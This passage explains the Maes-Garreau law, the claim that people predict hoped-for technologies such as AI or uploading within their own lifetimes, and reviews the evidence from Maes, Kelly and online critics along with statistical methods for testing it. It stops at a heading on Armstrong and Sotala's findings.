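# Do forecasters predict AI within their own lifetimes? Tests of the Maes-Garreau law

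## What does the Maes-Garreau law say, and where does it come from?

The Maes-Garreau law is the conjecture that people tend to expect the technologies they hope for to arrive within their own lifetimes, and perhaps only just in time. Kevin Kelly proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Joel Garreau, an American journalist. According to Edge's *The Technium*, Kelly helped launch *Wired* magazine in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999.

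Kelly was responding to forecasts about superhuman machines and the transfer of human minds into computers. Most later tests have instead used forecasts of a machine roughly as capable as a person, because a fair number of people have publicly predicted a date for one and their ages are often known. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared such dates with the years in which the predictors could expect to die. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later compared the predictors' ages with how long they thought AI would take. Neither found much sign of the law. Kelly made more than one claim in his essay, so how far these results count against him depends on which claim we consider.

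### From a talk in Linz to a law

Some of Maes's colleagues at MIT hoped to escape death by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. (Kelly and others at the time called this "downloading.") They reasoned that a mind running on silicon could be moved to new hardware indefinitely. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, expressed a similar hope in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* He expected that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains and then decide how long to live. Kelly's account does not name the colleagues Maes had in mind, so Minsky may or may not have been one of them.

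Maes was struck by the timing of these predictions, and in 1993 she gave a talk about it, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had supervised Maes as a postdoctoral researcher, was at the festival and described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Brooks recalls that Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and plotted the dates they gave alongside the years in which they would turn seventy. By his account, the two matched in every case. On this pattern, a man born in 1945 would have expected uploading in about 2015.

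Kelly reports that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, so later readers know it through Brooks. Maes's printed contribution to the festival, *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993), is about artificial animals. The table of contents of Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) also lists an essay by Kelly, along with contributions by Maes and Brooks.

Maes also suggested that the hopeful colleagues were all men because pregnancy and birth give women a more concrete experience of making a copy of themselves, and so less desire to live on in silicon. Kelly reported this theory but did not include it in the law.

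Garreau came to the subject as a reporter, and his book *Radical Evolution* (2005) covers much more than uploading. *The Future of Humankind*, a review in Scientific American, mentions superintelligent machines, bodies that do not age, direct links between brains and computers, and fully realistic virtual reality. Kelly credits Garreau with noticing the same hope as Maes and extending it to other technologies. The idea is that once people can imagine a technology as plausibly achievable, they tend to predict it will arrive soon, within their own lifetimes.

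Garreau's claim, as Kelly relays it, is broader than Maes's and less specific about timing. It is only that the predicted date comes before the forecaster dies, while the dates in Brooks's story fall when the forecasters reach seventy. Kelly combined the two observations under one name without resolving this difference.

### Kelly's definitions

*The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) defines a forecaster's Maes-Garreau point as the "latest possible date a prediction can come true" while the forecaster is still alive. Kelly places it one year before the end of the forecaster's life expectancy. For someone born in 1960 who can expect to live to eighty, the point is 2039.

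Kelly then states the law: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." He uses the term both for a date and for the years leading up to it, and the natural reading of "within" is "on or before that date."

The word "most" allows exceptions, so a few forecasters who expect a technology in two centuries do not refute the law. "Favorable" restricts it to predictions of things the forecaster would welcome, so a prediction of superhuman AI in ten years from someone who dreads it is not evidence for or against the law. Later tests dropped this restriction. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of dated AI predictions and did not sort them by whether the predictor looked forward to the event.

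Kelly offers two reasons why the law might hold. People who hope a technology will save them from death have a motive to believe it will come in time. People also find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so the futures they can picture tend to fall within their lifetimes. He calls the law a "general hypothesis" and admits he has not looked at many predictions of other technologies.

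His essay also includes a less-discussed corollary that a society's "official future", meaning its far-off utopia, has to be beyond what anyone can imagine, and so should begin at least one average lifespan away. Predictions of utopia a century from now therefore fit this corollary, though they would count against the law if read as ordinary favorable predictions.

### A weak version and a strong version

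Read literally, Kelly's law makes a weak claim, that most predicted dates fall within the predictor's expected lifetime, no matter where in it. Kelly opens his essay with a stronger observation, that the dates Maes's colleagues gave "seem to cluster right before the years they were expected to die". On this strong version, predicted dates cluster close to the predictor's expected death, typically just before it.

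If the person born in 1960 makes a forecast in 2000, she is forty and has forty years left to live.

| Her predicted date | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | fits | does not fit (thirty years too early) |
| 2037 | fits | fits |
| 2042 | does not fit | a near miss |
| 2080 | does not fit | does not fit |

A group of thirty-year-olds who all expected AI within twenty years would fully satisfy the weak version of the law, even if none of them had thought about death. The strong version is much harder to satisfy by accident, because it requires a thirty-year-old to expect AI in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old to expect it in about ten.

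Kelly uses both versions. His formal statement is the weak one, and he tested that version on Singularity forecasts by counting how many of the predicted dates came before the forecaster's death. Near the end of the essay, he applies the strong version to a whole generation. He says the baby boomers were born around 1950 and can expect to live about eighty years, and he puts their collective point at 2040. He then lists what people expected to happen around 2040: the Singularity, China's economy overtaking that of the United States, a desktop computer with a human's computational power, and a peak in world population. But someone born in 1950 who lives eighty years dies in 2030, so by Kelly's own definition the point would be 2029. He seems to have used the year by which most of the generation will be dead. With the point at 2029, all of these events come about a decade too late for a typical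 boomer to see.

Later writers have mostly used the strong version, though not always consistently. Armstrong (2012) uses both in *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post that preceded his paper with Sotala. An opening note gives the weak version, that people will predict AI "coming before they die", but the analysis tests the strong one by looking for dates that cluster around the expected year of death. In their joint paper, Armstrong and Sotala settled on the strong version, and their perfect example is a predictor who expects AI at the exact end of his or her life. They counted dates on either side of that moment, so a forecast of AI two years after the predictor's death would support their version of the law even though it contradicts Kelly's.

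AI Impacts quotes Kelly's weak wording but summarises the law as people's tendency to predict exciting technologies "toward the end of their lifetimes", and says Kelly's own search supports only a very weakened version. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, discussion notes on Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, says that people predict revolutionary changes "just within their lifetimes". The strong reading still appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites Kelly for the view that AI experts are strongly biased towards dates near the end of their lives. This also narrows his claim from people in general to experts.

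When writers report that the evidence does not support the Maes-Garreau law, they usually mean that it does not show predicted dates for AI clustering near the forecasters' own expected deaths. Many forecasters, perhaps most, may still expect to live to see AI.

### Three events that forecasters date

Writers on the law also differ about what the forecaster is predicting, and this difference affects whether we should expect the law to hold.

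Uploading, the technology in Maes's talk, would save a person from death directly, at least for those who accept that the copy is the same person. The Singularity, in Kelly's essay, is the moment when a superhuman AI is running, after which people cannot imagine what will happen. The believers Kelly describes expected that such an AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately, so anybody who survived until the Singularity would be safe for good. The later tests concern human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala define as a machine capable of cognitive performance comparable to a human's. Such a machine might do a great deal of useful work, including medical research, but its arrival would not by itself keep anyone alive.

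If forecasters skew their dates because they hope technology will save them from death, the bias should be strongest for uploading and the Singularity. AI Impacts makes this point and concludes that the law could plausibly be true of some technologies and false of human-level AI. The distinction is less clear for forecasters who expect human-level AI to lead quickly to uploading and the Singularity, since they would have a similar reason to want it early.

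Whether Ray Kurzweil's forecasts support the law depends on which forecast one uses and how long one assumes he will live. Kurzweil, a computer scientist and futurist, expects human-level AI by 2029 and the merging of human minds with AI around 2045. He gave both dates in a 2005 book and, PC Gamer reports, has stood by them since. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, about a Singularity conference in 2011, describes 2045 as the year in which he thinks humans will achieve immortality. Kurzweil was born in 1948. If he lives to eighty, he will die in 2028. His date for human-level AI is then one year after his death, which almost fits the strong version of the law, while his date for immortality is seventeen years after it. If he lives to a hundred, both dates fall within his lifetime, and the immortality date comes just before his death.

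### Why it matters whether the law is true

A forecast is useful to other people insofar as it reflects something about the world that they do not already know. Suppose two researchers have read the same papers and hold the same views about the technology, but one was born in 1950 and the other in 1980. If each predicts that AI will arrive in the year they turn eighty, they will say 2030 and 2060. An outsider might mistake the thirty-year gap for a disagreement about AI and look for the technical argument behind it, but the gap comes only from the difference in their ages.

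Agreement among forecasters can mislead in the same way. If most people who publish forecasts are of similar age, their dates will cluster and look like independent agreement. This worry underlies Kelly's remarks on 2040.

The bias can be partial. A forecaster might start from the evidence and then shift the answer by a few years towards a date they could live to see. The forecast would still carry some information about AI, but less than it appears to. Armstrong and Sotala brought up the law for this reason, as one of two explanations that people had offered for the poor quality of expert forecasts. The other was that forecasters of any age predict AI in fifteen to twenty-five years, which is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also raises the law, in discussing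 how much confidence people who plan for AI can place in predicted dates.

AI Impacts treats the law as one instance of a broader suspicion that wishful thinking drives predictions about AI. Most forms of that suspicion are hard to test because a forecaster's wishes are private. The Maes-Garreau law is easier to test because it ties the wish to the forecaster's year of birth, which is often public.

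## What evidence did Maes and Kelly have?

The law is based on Maes's comparison and on a chart Kelly made for his essay. Maes's comparison was good evidence for the strong version of the law if Brooks described it accurately, but nobody can check it now. Kelly's chart is easier to examine, but it gives little support even to the weak version.

### Maes's comparison

*The Maes-Garreau Point* quotes Brooks as reporting a perfect match between the dates people predicted for uploading and their own seventieth birthdays. Taken literally, this means that a predictor born in 1930 gave a date twenty-five years earlier than one born in 1955, and it is hard to see how the technology could explain that difference.

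Brooks does not say how many predictors Maes found, who they were, or how close a predicted date had to be to the predictor's seventieth birthday to count as a match. These details affect how likely it is that the matches were luck. Suppose the predictors were between thirty and sixty, their dates were spread evenly over the next fifty years, and a match meant falling within ten years of a seventieth birthday. Each person would have a 40 percent chance of matching by luck. The chance that everyone matched would be about 6 percent with three people and about one in ten thousand with ten.

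That calculation also assumes that the predictors chose their dates independently. Suppose six colleagues born between 1943 and 1950 had all seen the same projection of computer speeds and all said 2017. They would turn seventy between 2013 and 2020, so every one of them would match to within four years, even if none had considered his age. Maes's result is much stronger evidence if her predictors differed widely in age, but Brooks does not say whether they did.

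The choice of seventy raises a similar problem. Brooks calls it "three score and ten", the biblical lifespan, but a middle-aged man in 1993 could expect to live somewhat longer. A date at seventy would come a few years before his death, which suits the strong version. But if Maes tried several ages and kept the one that fitted best, some of the fit came from choosing the age that way. Kelly's account also suggests that Maes noticed the pattern among her colleagues before she gave the talk. If those colleagues were in her sample, as seems likely, she tested the idea partly on the data that had suggested it.

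Brooks published the story nine years after the talk, and he tells it partly as a joke about people who expected to be "remarkably lucky". A rough tendency can easily become a perfect match in a story like that. Without Maes's data, we cannot tell whether this happened.

### Kelly's chart and the hundred-year lifespan

In 2007 Kelly tried to fill the gap. With a researcher's help, he gathered every prediction of the Singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birthdates, and published the result as a chart. Maes, according to Brooks, had instead collected predicted dates for uploading. The difference would have mattered little for her colleagues, who expected uploading to follow the Singularity at once, but other people use the word "Singularity" for other events.

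*The Maes-Garreau Point* reports that in half of the cases the predictor expected the Singularity before his own death, "assuming they live to be 100." Kelly adds that this was particularly true of cases from the last fifty years, but gives no separate figure for them. His law requires "most," so half is too few, even though he assumed a lifespan that few people reach.

The number of predictions that fall within the forecaster's lifetime depends heavily on the assumed lifespan, and the early evidence uses three different ones. Maes assumed 70 years. Kelly assumed 100 for his chart and, later in the same essay, 80 for baby boomers. Someone born in 1950 would die in 2020 under Maes's assumption, in 2050 under Kelly's first and in 2030 under his second. If that person predicted the Singularity for 2040, it would fall within their lifetime only if they were assumed to live to 100.

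Whether a prediction falls within the forecaster's lifetime can depend on how long we assume the forecaster would live. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to pass for human in a short typed conversation a fair part of the time. He was born in 1912, so he would have been eighty-eight in 2000. The predicted date falls after his death if we assume he would live to seventy or eighty, but before it if we assume a hundred. (He died at forty-one, but the law concerns how long people could expect to live.) This example doesn't add to Kelly's evidence, because Turing was predicting a conversational machine rather than a Singularity, and Kelly's chart omits him.

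The same thing happens within the chart. Readers who discussed it online from December 2009 identified several of its entries, including those for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Here are four of them, recounted under each assumption:

| Predictor | Born | Date on Kelly's chart | Age at that date | Within a life of 70? | Of 80? | Of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
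| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1979 | 2005 | 26 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nick Bostrom | 1973 | 2004 | 31 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2045 | 97 | no | no | yes |
| Marvin Minsky | 1927 | 2070 | 143 | no | no | no |

Two of the four dates fall within a life of seventy or eighty years, and three fall within a life of a hundred. If we add Turing, the counts are two out of five and four out of five. The readers singled out these entries for criticism, so they may not be typical of the chart, but they show how much a count can depend on the assumed age at death.

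Kelly gave every predictor a lifespan of a hundred years, which makes the law easier to satisfy whatever they believed. The figure could be defended on the grounds that people who expect great advances in medicine may sincerely expect to live that long, and a bias would presumably depend on their own expectations rather than on actuarial life expectancy. But Kelly would then need to know what each predictor expected.

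### Why "half within a lifetime" does not show clustering

Even if the count were reliable, it would be evidence only about the weak version. For example, ten forecasters might all be forty and expect to live to a hundred. If five predict the Singularity in five to twenty-five years and the other five predict it in a century or more, half the dates fall within the forecasters' lifetimes, but none is near the end of a life. If the first five instead predicted it in fifty-five to fifty-nine years, that would be a strong sign of clustering, but Kelly's count would still be one half.

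The entries for Yudkowsky and Bostrom show the same problem. Both support the weak version. But if someone expects the Singularity to arrive when he is twenty-six and he lives to eighty, his date is fifty-four years too early for the strong version, which predicts a date just before his death. To test for clustering, Kelly would have had to report how far each date fell from the predictor's expected death. To show any bias at all, he would also have needed a rough estimate of how many dates would fall within the predictors' lifetimes without one.

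### The convergence on 2040

Kelly's other evidence is his list of large changes that people expected around 2040, when he says most baby boomers should be dead. Even if we accept that year, the list can't show that the boomers' mortality explains the dates, because Kelly does not say who made any of the forecasts or how old they were. If his explanation is right, boomers should have made the forecasts, and people born in 1920 or 1980 should have given different dates.

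Most of the items on the list also have an obvious explanation unrelated to anyone's death. Demographers project when world population will peak from birth and death rates, and economists can estimate when China's economy will overtake America's by comparing growth rates. Forecasters aged 25 and 75 would get the same year from the same figures. The date for a desktop computer with a human's computational power comes from extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

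The items on Kelly's list are not independent either. Some forecasts of the Singularity, including Kurzweil's, rest on the same growth in computing power. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting human intelligence to multiply a billionfold by 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* treats that date as the point when hardware reaches a certain level, and says it is unclear why any particular event should happen then. Two items on the list may therefore agree because both extend the same trend.

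Kelly also describes 2040 as the average date for the Singularity. An average can fall in a year that hardly anyone predicted. The four dates in the table above have an average of 2031, but the nearest of them is fourteen years from it. We would need to see the spread of the predictions behind Kelly's average to know whether they converge.

Finally, Kelly chose which events to list. In 2007 people were also making forecasts for 2020, 2030 and 2050, and someone could probably have assembled a similar list for any of those years. Not every prediction on his list is clearly "favorable" either, since some people would welcome China having the larger economy and others would not.

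### Were the entries on the chart sound?

The 2009 online discussion began with a reader who found Kelly's essay disturbing, because the reader had predicted that uploading would arrive only ten or twenty years after their own likely death, judging by family history. Another participant found the method interesting but the data terrible. The main complaint was that Kelly had reduced people's views to single years that did not represent them, and had done so inconsistently.

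According to this critic, Bostrom never predicted a Singularity in 2004, but spread his probability over the whole twenty-first century, with a good deal left for later. This could change whether we count his prediction as falling within his lifetime. He would be seventy-seven in 2050, so a mid-century date falls within a life of eighty years but not seventy, and a date near the end of the century falls outside even a life of a hundred.

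The 2005 date given for Yudkowsky was the low end of a range. In a remark quoted in the discussion, he said he would once have answered "2005 to 2020", because he widened his real guess of roughly 2008 to 2015 to be safe. Another old text of his gives 2005 as a target he thought he might reach with a hundred million dollars a year, which is closer to a plan than a forecast. He had since disowned his early writings. However, another participant pointed out that using 2020 instead would not have hurt Kelly's theory. Yudkowsky would be forty-one that year, so the error doesn't change the count.

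The choice of which date to use from a range makes a large difference for Minsky. The chart lists 2070 for him, but he had also said that AI would most likely take between five and five hundred years. If Kelly had used the low end of that range, as he did with Yudkowsky, Minsky's predicted date would have fallen within an assumed lifespan of a hundred years, and possibly within the shorter ones too, depending on when he said it. With 2070, it falls outside all of them. Neither date fairly summarizes so wide a range.

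For Kurzweil, it is unclear which event to count. The critic observed that Kurzweil expected brain emulation and life extension in the decade before 2045. If hope of survival is the motive behind the law, those earlier dates are the relevant ones. Kurzweil would still be in his eighties or nineties by then, so he would again count as living to see the technology only if we assume a lifespan well beyond eighty.

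The critic also found the list oddly short. It left out Turing and I. J. Good, the statistician who wrote early on about machines that could design better machines. It also left out Stephen Hawking, Daniel Dennett and other well-known people who, the critic said, expected superintelligent AI to arrive long after their own deaths. The critic suspected that Kelly's researcher had searched for the word "Singularity" and missed people who described the same thing in other words. If so, the true share of predictions that fall within the forecaster's lifetime may be lower than half.

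Public predictions are also likely to skew early because people who think the Singularity is more than a century away have less reason to talk about it, so a search for public statements will miss many of them. This would produce a surplus of dates within people's lifetimes even if no individual forecast were biased. Another participant suggested that public predictions might also skew late, since a very distant or very vague date is safe to give in public. Nobody in the discussion had data on which effect was larger.

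The critic proposed surveying living people, selected on some basis other than having made a public prediction, and asking each for a range or a spread of probabilities. Another participant suggested using each person's earliest prediction, made before evidence could correct an initial bias. That suggestion has some appeal, but people may not have thought very carefully about their early predictions.

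### Did younger people predict later dates?

If people predict that the Singularity will come near the end of their own lives, younger people should generally give later dates. A participant in the discussion reported that several people at the Singularity Institute, a research organization later renamed MIRI, had looked for this pattern. The younger people in their sample did not seem to predict systematically later dates. This is only modest evidence against the strong version of the law, because the participant gave neither the sample size nor the figures.

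The same participant described several reasons other than fear of death why age and predictions might be connected. Some older researchers had moved their dates later because they had seen the 1980s enthusiasm for AI collapse. Others from that period avoided public predictions for fear of raising expectations and harming the field again. The younger people who had chosen to work on human-level AI tended to be those who thought it was close. These effects could make young people's dates earlier than old people's, and so could hide a moderate Maes-Garreau effect. A simple comparison of ages would not separate these effects from a Maes-Garreau effect.

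The participant also said that clever people outside the field, of various ages, tended to give estimates spread widely around the middle of the century. This looks like evidence against the strong version, since people of different ages gave similar dates. But another participant took it as evidence for the law, reasoning that humans can live to about 120, twenty years longer than Kelly assumed, so only someone already over eighty could be sure of missing 2050. By that standard, almost any adult's prediction of AI by mid-century would count as evidence for the law, whatever the reason for the prediction.

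Nearly three years later, someone asked whether the data behind the Singularity Institute's finding would ever appear, and was told that a large spreadsheet of predictions existed and that Armstrong's work with Sotala was based on an improved version of it.

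## What pattern would the law leave in the data?

To test the law on a collection of predictions, we need to know what the data would look like if the law were true, and what they would look like if forecasters' ages had no effect on their answers. Kelly's count lacks the second comparison. We can work out both patterns with simple arithmetic. Unnamed forecasters in the examples below are hypothetical, and their figures are invented.

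### The death gap

Call the forecaster's age when she makes the prediction A, and the number of years she thinks AI will take W, the waiting time. L is the age at which she can expect to die. If she is right, she will be A + W years old when AI arrives, or would have been if she had lived. The death gap, D, is the difference between that age and her expected age at death:

D = A + W − L

A forty-year-old who expects AI in thirty years and death at eighty has a death gap of 40 + 30 − 80 = −10, so she thinks AI will come ten years before she dies. Subtracting her expected year of death from her predicted year of AI gives the same number. A positive gap means the forecaster expects to die before AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala use the same sign convention.

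Under the weak version of the law, D is zero or less for most people. (Kelly puts the Maes-Garreau point a year before death, so D should strictly be −1 or less, but AI forecasts are too rough for one year to matter.) Under the strong version, D is close to zero, so W is close to L − A, the number of years the forecaster has left. Someone a year older has about a year less to live, so W should fall by one year for each year of age.

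The comparison case is age-blind forecasting, in which waiting times are unrelated to age. Forecasters may still disagree widely, some saying ten years and others two hundred, as long as the old and the young give the same mix of answers. The average waiting time is then the same at every age, while D rises by one year for each year of age because older people have fewer years left to live.

The table shows four forecasters who all expect to live to eighty. In the age-blind case, everyone says "in 20 years."

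| Age | Years left | W, age-blind | D, age-blind | W, strong version | D, strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 | −30 | 50 | 0 |
| 45 | 35 | 20 | −15 | 35 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 20 | +15 | 5 | 0 |

Three of the four age-blind forecasters predict AI by their expected death, so the group satisfies the weak version without any bias. How many do so depends on the ages in the group. If all four were seventy and said "in 20 years", they would all be predicting AI after their expected deaths.

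Real forecasts have roughly this shape. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong reports that over a third of the forecasts in his collection predicted AI in fifteen to twenty-five years. Any such forecast from a fifty-year-old puts AI before their eightieth birthday. So it isn't surprising if most dates in a fairly young sample fall within the forecasters' lifetimes, and that alone can't show that hope influenced anyone's date.

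The sixty-year-old in the table gives the same answer in both cases. As with Maes's predictors, we can tell the two explanations apart only if the forecasters differ widely in age.

The forecasts also need to come from different people. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as his date for human-level AI. In 2005 he was 57 and had 24 years to wait, and in 2024 he was 76 and had five. His waiting time fell by one year for each year he aged, as the strong version requires, but anyone who keeps to a fixed date will produce this pattern. Several forecasts from one person should therefore not count as separate evidence.

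### Weaker forms of the bias

A partial bias would leave a weaker version of the same pattern. If the evidence suggests twenty years to all four forecasters and each moves 30 percent of the way from there towards the end of their own life, their waiting times become 29, 24.5, 20 and 15.5 years, falling by 0.3 years for each year of age. In general, the size of the slope equals the fraction of the way that people move, so the slope measures the strength of the bias from zero (age-blind) to minus one (the full strong version).

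That calculation assumes that young people push their dates later, towards their own deaths. Under Kelly's main explanation, they have no reason to. A thirty-year-old who hopes that AI will save her, and already thinks it is twenty years away, doesn't need to change her forecast. Only people whose honest estimate falls after their expected death have a motive to change it. In the example, the seventy-five-year-old would say five years instead of twenty, and the other three would still say twenty. The death gaps would be −30, −15, 0 and 0.

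In a larger sample with more varied estimates, this one-sided bias would leave many dates just before the forecasters' expected deaths and few just after. Armstrong and Sotala counted dates within five years before or after death. Their count would rise if someone moved a forecast from forty years after death to one year before it, but not if the move was from two years after to one year before. Comparing the number of dates just before death with the number just after would reveal both kinds of move.

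### Shuffling the waiting times

We can estimate how many predictions would fit the law by chance by shuffling the forecasters' own answers. We randomly reassign the waiting times among the forecasters, so that a seventy-year-old might receive a thirty-year-old's answer. We then compute the new death gaps and count how many are zero or less, and how many are within five years of zero. Repeating this several thousand times gives the range of counts that would be typical if age and waiting time were unrelated. If the real count is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, age probably matters. A reader of *AI timeline predictions* asked Sotala for essentially this comparison.

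We can assign the strong-version answers from the table, 50, 35, 20 and 5 years, to the four forecasters in twenty-four ways, few enough to check by hand. On average across these arrangements, 2.5 of the four dates fall within the forecasters' lifetimes, and one falls within five years of death. Only the original arrangement puts all four dates within the forecasters' lifetimes, and no other puts all four near death. The chance of getting it at random is one in twenty-four, or about 4 percent, so even a perfect match among four people would be only modest evidence for the law.

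In the age-blind answers, everyone says twenty years, so shuffling them changes nothing. Three of the four dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime both in the real data and in every shuffle. We should expect 75 percent even without the law, so that figure doesn't support it.

Shuffling can detect only a bias that differs with age. Suppose hope leads every forecaster to halve the waiting time that the evidence suggests. Wishful thinking will then lead many more of them to expect to live to see AI. But the shuffled waiting times will be just as short as the real ones, so the test will not detect the bias. To detect it, we would need an independent estimate of how long AI should take, or a comparison with people who do not want AI to arrive.

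The test can also go wrong if the predictions come from different periods. Armstrong found no waiting times longer than fifty years among the predictions in his collection made before the 1990s, while later forecasters were more willing to give very long ones. If the later forecasters were also older, age and waiting time would rise together because opinion had changed, and this could hide a real Maes-Garreau effect. The same change could create a false effect if the later forecasters were younger. One remedy is to shuffle answers only among people who predicted in the same decade, though a small collection may leave very few people in each group.

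### How strong a correlation should we expect?

Another test measures the correlation between age and waiting time. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If forecasts don't depend on age, it should be about zero. Under the strong version of the law, it should be negative, but it will reach −1 only if everyone predicts that AI will arrive exactly at their expected death.

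To allow for less perfect forecasters, write

W = L − A + E

where E is the number of years by which a person's date misses his or her expected death. Suppose that L is the same for everyone and that E is unrelated to age. Let sA be the standard deviation of the forecasters' ages, which measures how widely they are spread around their average, and let sE be the standard deviation of the misses. The covariance of age and waiting time is then −sA², because age enters W only through the term −A. The variance of W is sA² + sE². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

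r = −sA / √(sA² + sE²)

The next table uses an illustrative age spread of twelve years. In its last column, the misses are assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Spread of misses, sE | Correlation of age and waiting time | Share of dates within five years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.77 | 38% |
| 20 years | −0.51 | 20% |
| 40 years | −0.29 | 10% |

With a spread of forty years, only one in ten predicted dates falls within five years of death, so the dates hardly cluster there. The correlation with age would still be noticeable. In the real predictions, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, much closer to zero than any figure in the table.

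A partial bias would be harder to detect. If forecasters shift their predictions only 30 percent of the way towards the end of their lives, we replace sA in the formula with 0.3 × sA. The correlation is then −0.34 when the spread unrelated to age is ten years, and −0.09 when it is forty. A narrow range of ages also weakens the correlation. Under the full strong version, with a spread unrelated to age of ten years, reducing the spread of ages from twelve years to five weakens the correlation from −0.77 to −0.45.

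The formula somewhat overstates how well the test would detect the law, because a waiting time cannot be negative. A seventy-five-year-old with five years left can miss by forty years only on the late side, because a date forty years too early would already have passed. Older people's misses would therefore tend to be late, which would make waiting times fall less steeply with age. A few very distant dates can also greatly increase the spread and reduce the correlation, whatever the other forecasters predict, and twelve of the predictions in Armstrong's collection were more than seventy-five years away.

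L does not appear in the formula. If everyone expected AI to arrive in the year they turned 110, waiting times would fall by one year for each year of age, and the correlation would be as strong as if everyone had chosen eighty. But nearly all of them would expect to die before then, so the data would contradict both versions of the law. A strong negative correlation would show that forecasters tie their dates to their own ages, but we would still need the death gaps to see whether those dates fall near their deaths.

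### Why the death gap rises with age

Armstrong and Sotala plotted the death gap against age. The points would lie in a level band around zero if the strong version of the law were true, and around a rising line if forecasters took no account of their age. The line would rise because age is one of the terms used to calculate the death gap, so the slope would not be evidence that age affects people's forecasts. If waiting times are unrelated to age and have a standard deviation of forty years, ages with a standard deviation of twelve years will still have a correlation of +0.29 with the death gap. If both standard deviations are twelve years, the correlation is +0.71.

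Statisticians have long known about this kind of problem. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator can have a correlation of around 0.5 even when the underlying quantities are unrelated. Differences can cause a similar problem. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) examined claims that a patient's early test score predicts recovery almost perfectly. Researchers calculate recovery by subtracting the early score from a later one, so the early score is part of both quantities they compare.

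Hope and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated patients. They gave each one a random early score, added a fixed improvement, and capped the result at the top of the scale. Early scores correlated with recovery at −0.90. They then shuffled the later scores among the patients, which removed any real link between the two, and the correlation with recovery was still −0.88.

Their general formula includes the one for the Maes-Garreau law as a special case. The forecaster's current age replaces the early score, the forecaster's predicted age when AI arrives replaces the later score, and the difference between them is the waiting time. In the stroke studies, a strong correlation could mislead people because it might appear even when early scores were unrelated to later ones. A test of the law should detect that lack of relationship, since the strong version implies that thirty-year-olds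 and seventy-year-olds expect to be roughly the same age when AI arrives. For age-blind forecasters, the predicted age rises with current age. The correlation between age and waiting time is therefore a fair test, while the one between age and the death gap needs a comparison with shuffled data.

### How long can a forecaster expect to live?

The examples so far have used eighty as everyone's expected age at death. But a person's expected age at death rises as she gets older, because the average at birth includes people who die at ages she has already passed. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates that 59 percent of newborns would reach eighty at the death rates of 2024. Its figures imply that 84 percent of seventy-five-year-olds would.

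The next table applies their estimates to four hypothetical forecasters who all say "in 20 years."

| Age | Average years left | Expected age at death | D with L = 80 | D with the life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.3 | 80.3 | −30 | −30.3 |
| 45 | 36.5 | 81.5 | −15 | −16.5 |
| 60 | 23.6 | 83.6 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | +15 | +7.5 |

Assuming that everyone dies at eighty makes little difference to the younger forecasters' death gaps, but it makes the seventy-five-year-old's 7.5 years too high. Suppose she had instead predicted AI in 12.5 years, which is exactly her remaining life expectancy in the life table. Her prediction would fit the strong version perfectly, but the flat figure would give her a death gap of +7.5. She would then be wrongly classed as expecting to die well before AI arrived, and left out of a count of dates within five years of death.

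The flat figure doesn't work for people over eighty. An eighty-five-year-old who predicts AI this year would have a death gap of +5, as though he had died five years ago. In a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala said he solved this by setting the expected age at death for anyone over eighty to their current age, which he called "somewhat ugly." This assumes that the person is about to die, but according to Arias and colleagues, an eighty-five-year-old can expect another 6.7 years on average.

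The correct figure also changes the slope that the strong version implies. If forecasters predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their life expectancy in the life table, their waiting times would be about 50, 37, 24 and 13 years at the four ages, instead of 50, 35, 20 and 5. The waiting time would fall by about 0.84 years for each year of age, instead of a full year.

The life table is an approximation because it assumes that the death rates of 2024 will continue indefinitely. If medicine improves, today's thirty-year-olds will live longer on average than the table indicates. Testing a forecast from 1965 requires the death rates of that period and some estimate of how people then expected them to change. The expected age at death also differs by sex, at 78.1 for thirty-year-old men and 82.4 for thirty-year-old women, and Armstrong notes that the predictors in his collection were mainly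 men.

Even if we use an accurate average lifespan, individual forecasters may die earlier or later. A sixty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years has about a two-in-three chance of living to see it, but in a simple count we treat her survival as certain. We could instead add up the forecasters' chances of survival. For the four who say "in 20 years," these are about 96, 88, 67 and 14 percent, so on average 2.6 of them would live to see AI if they were right. If we assume everyone lives to eighty, we get three.

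The shuffling test remains valid even with a poor estimate of L, as long as we use the same estimate for the real and shuffled data, because forecasts that don't depend on age will still look like their shuffled versions. But the error can make a real effect harder to find, especially among the oldest forecasters. Their dates may cluster around their true expected deaths while we look for the cluster several years too early.

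## What did Armstrong and Sotala find?

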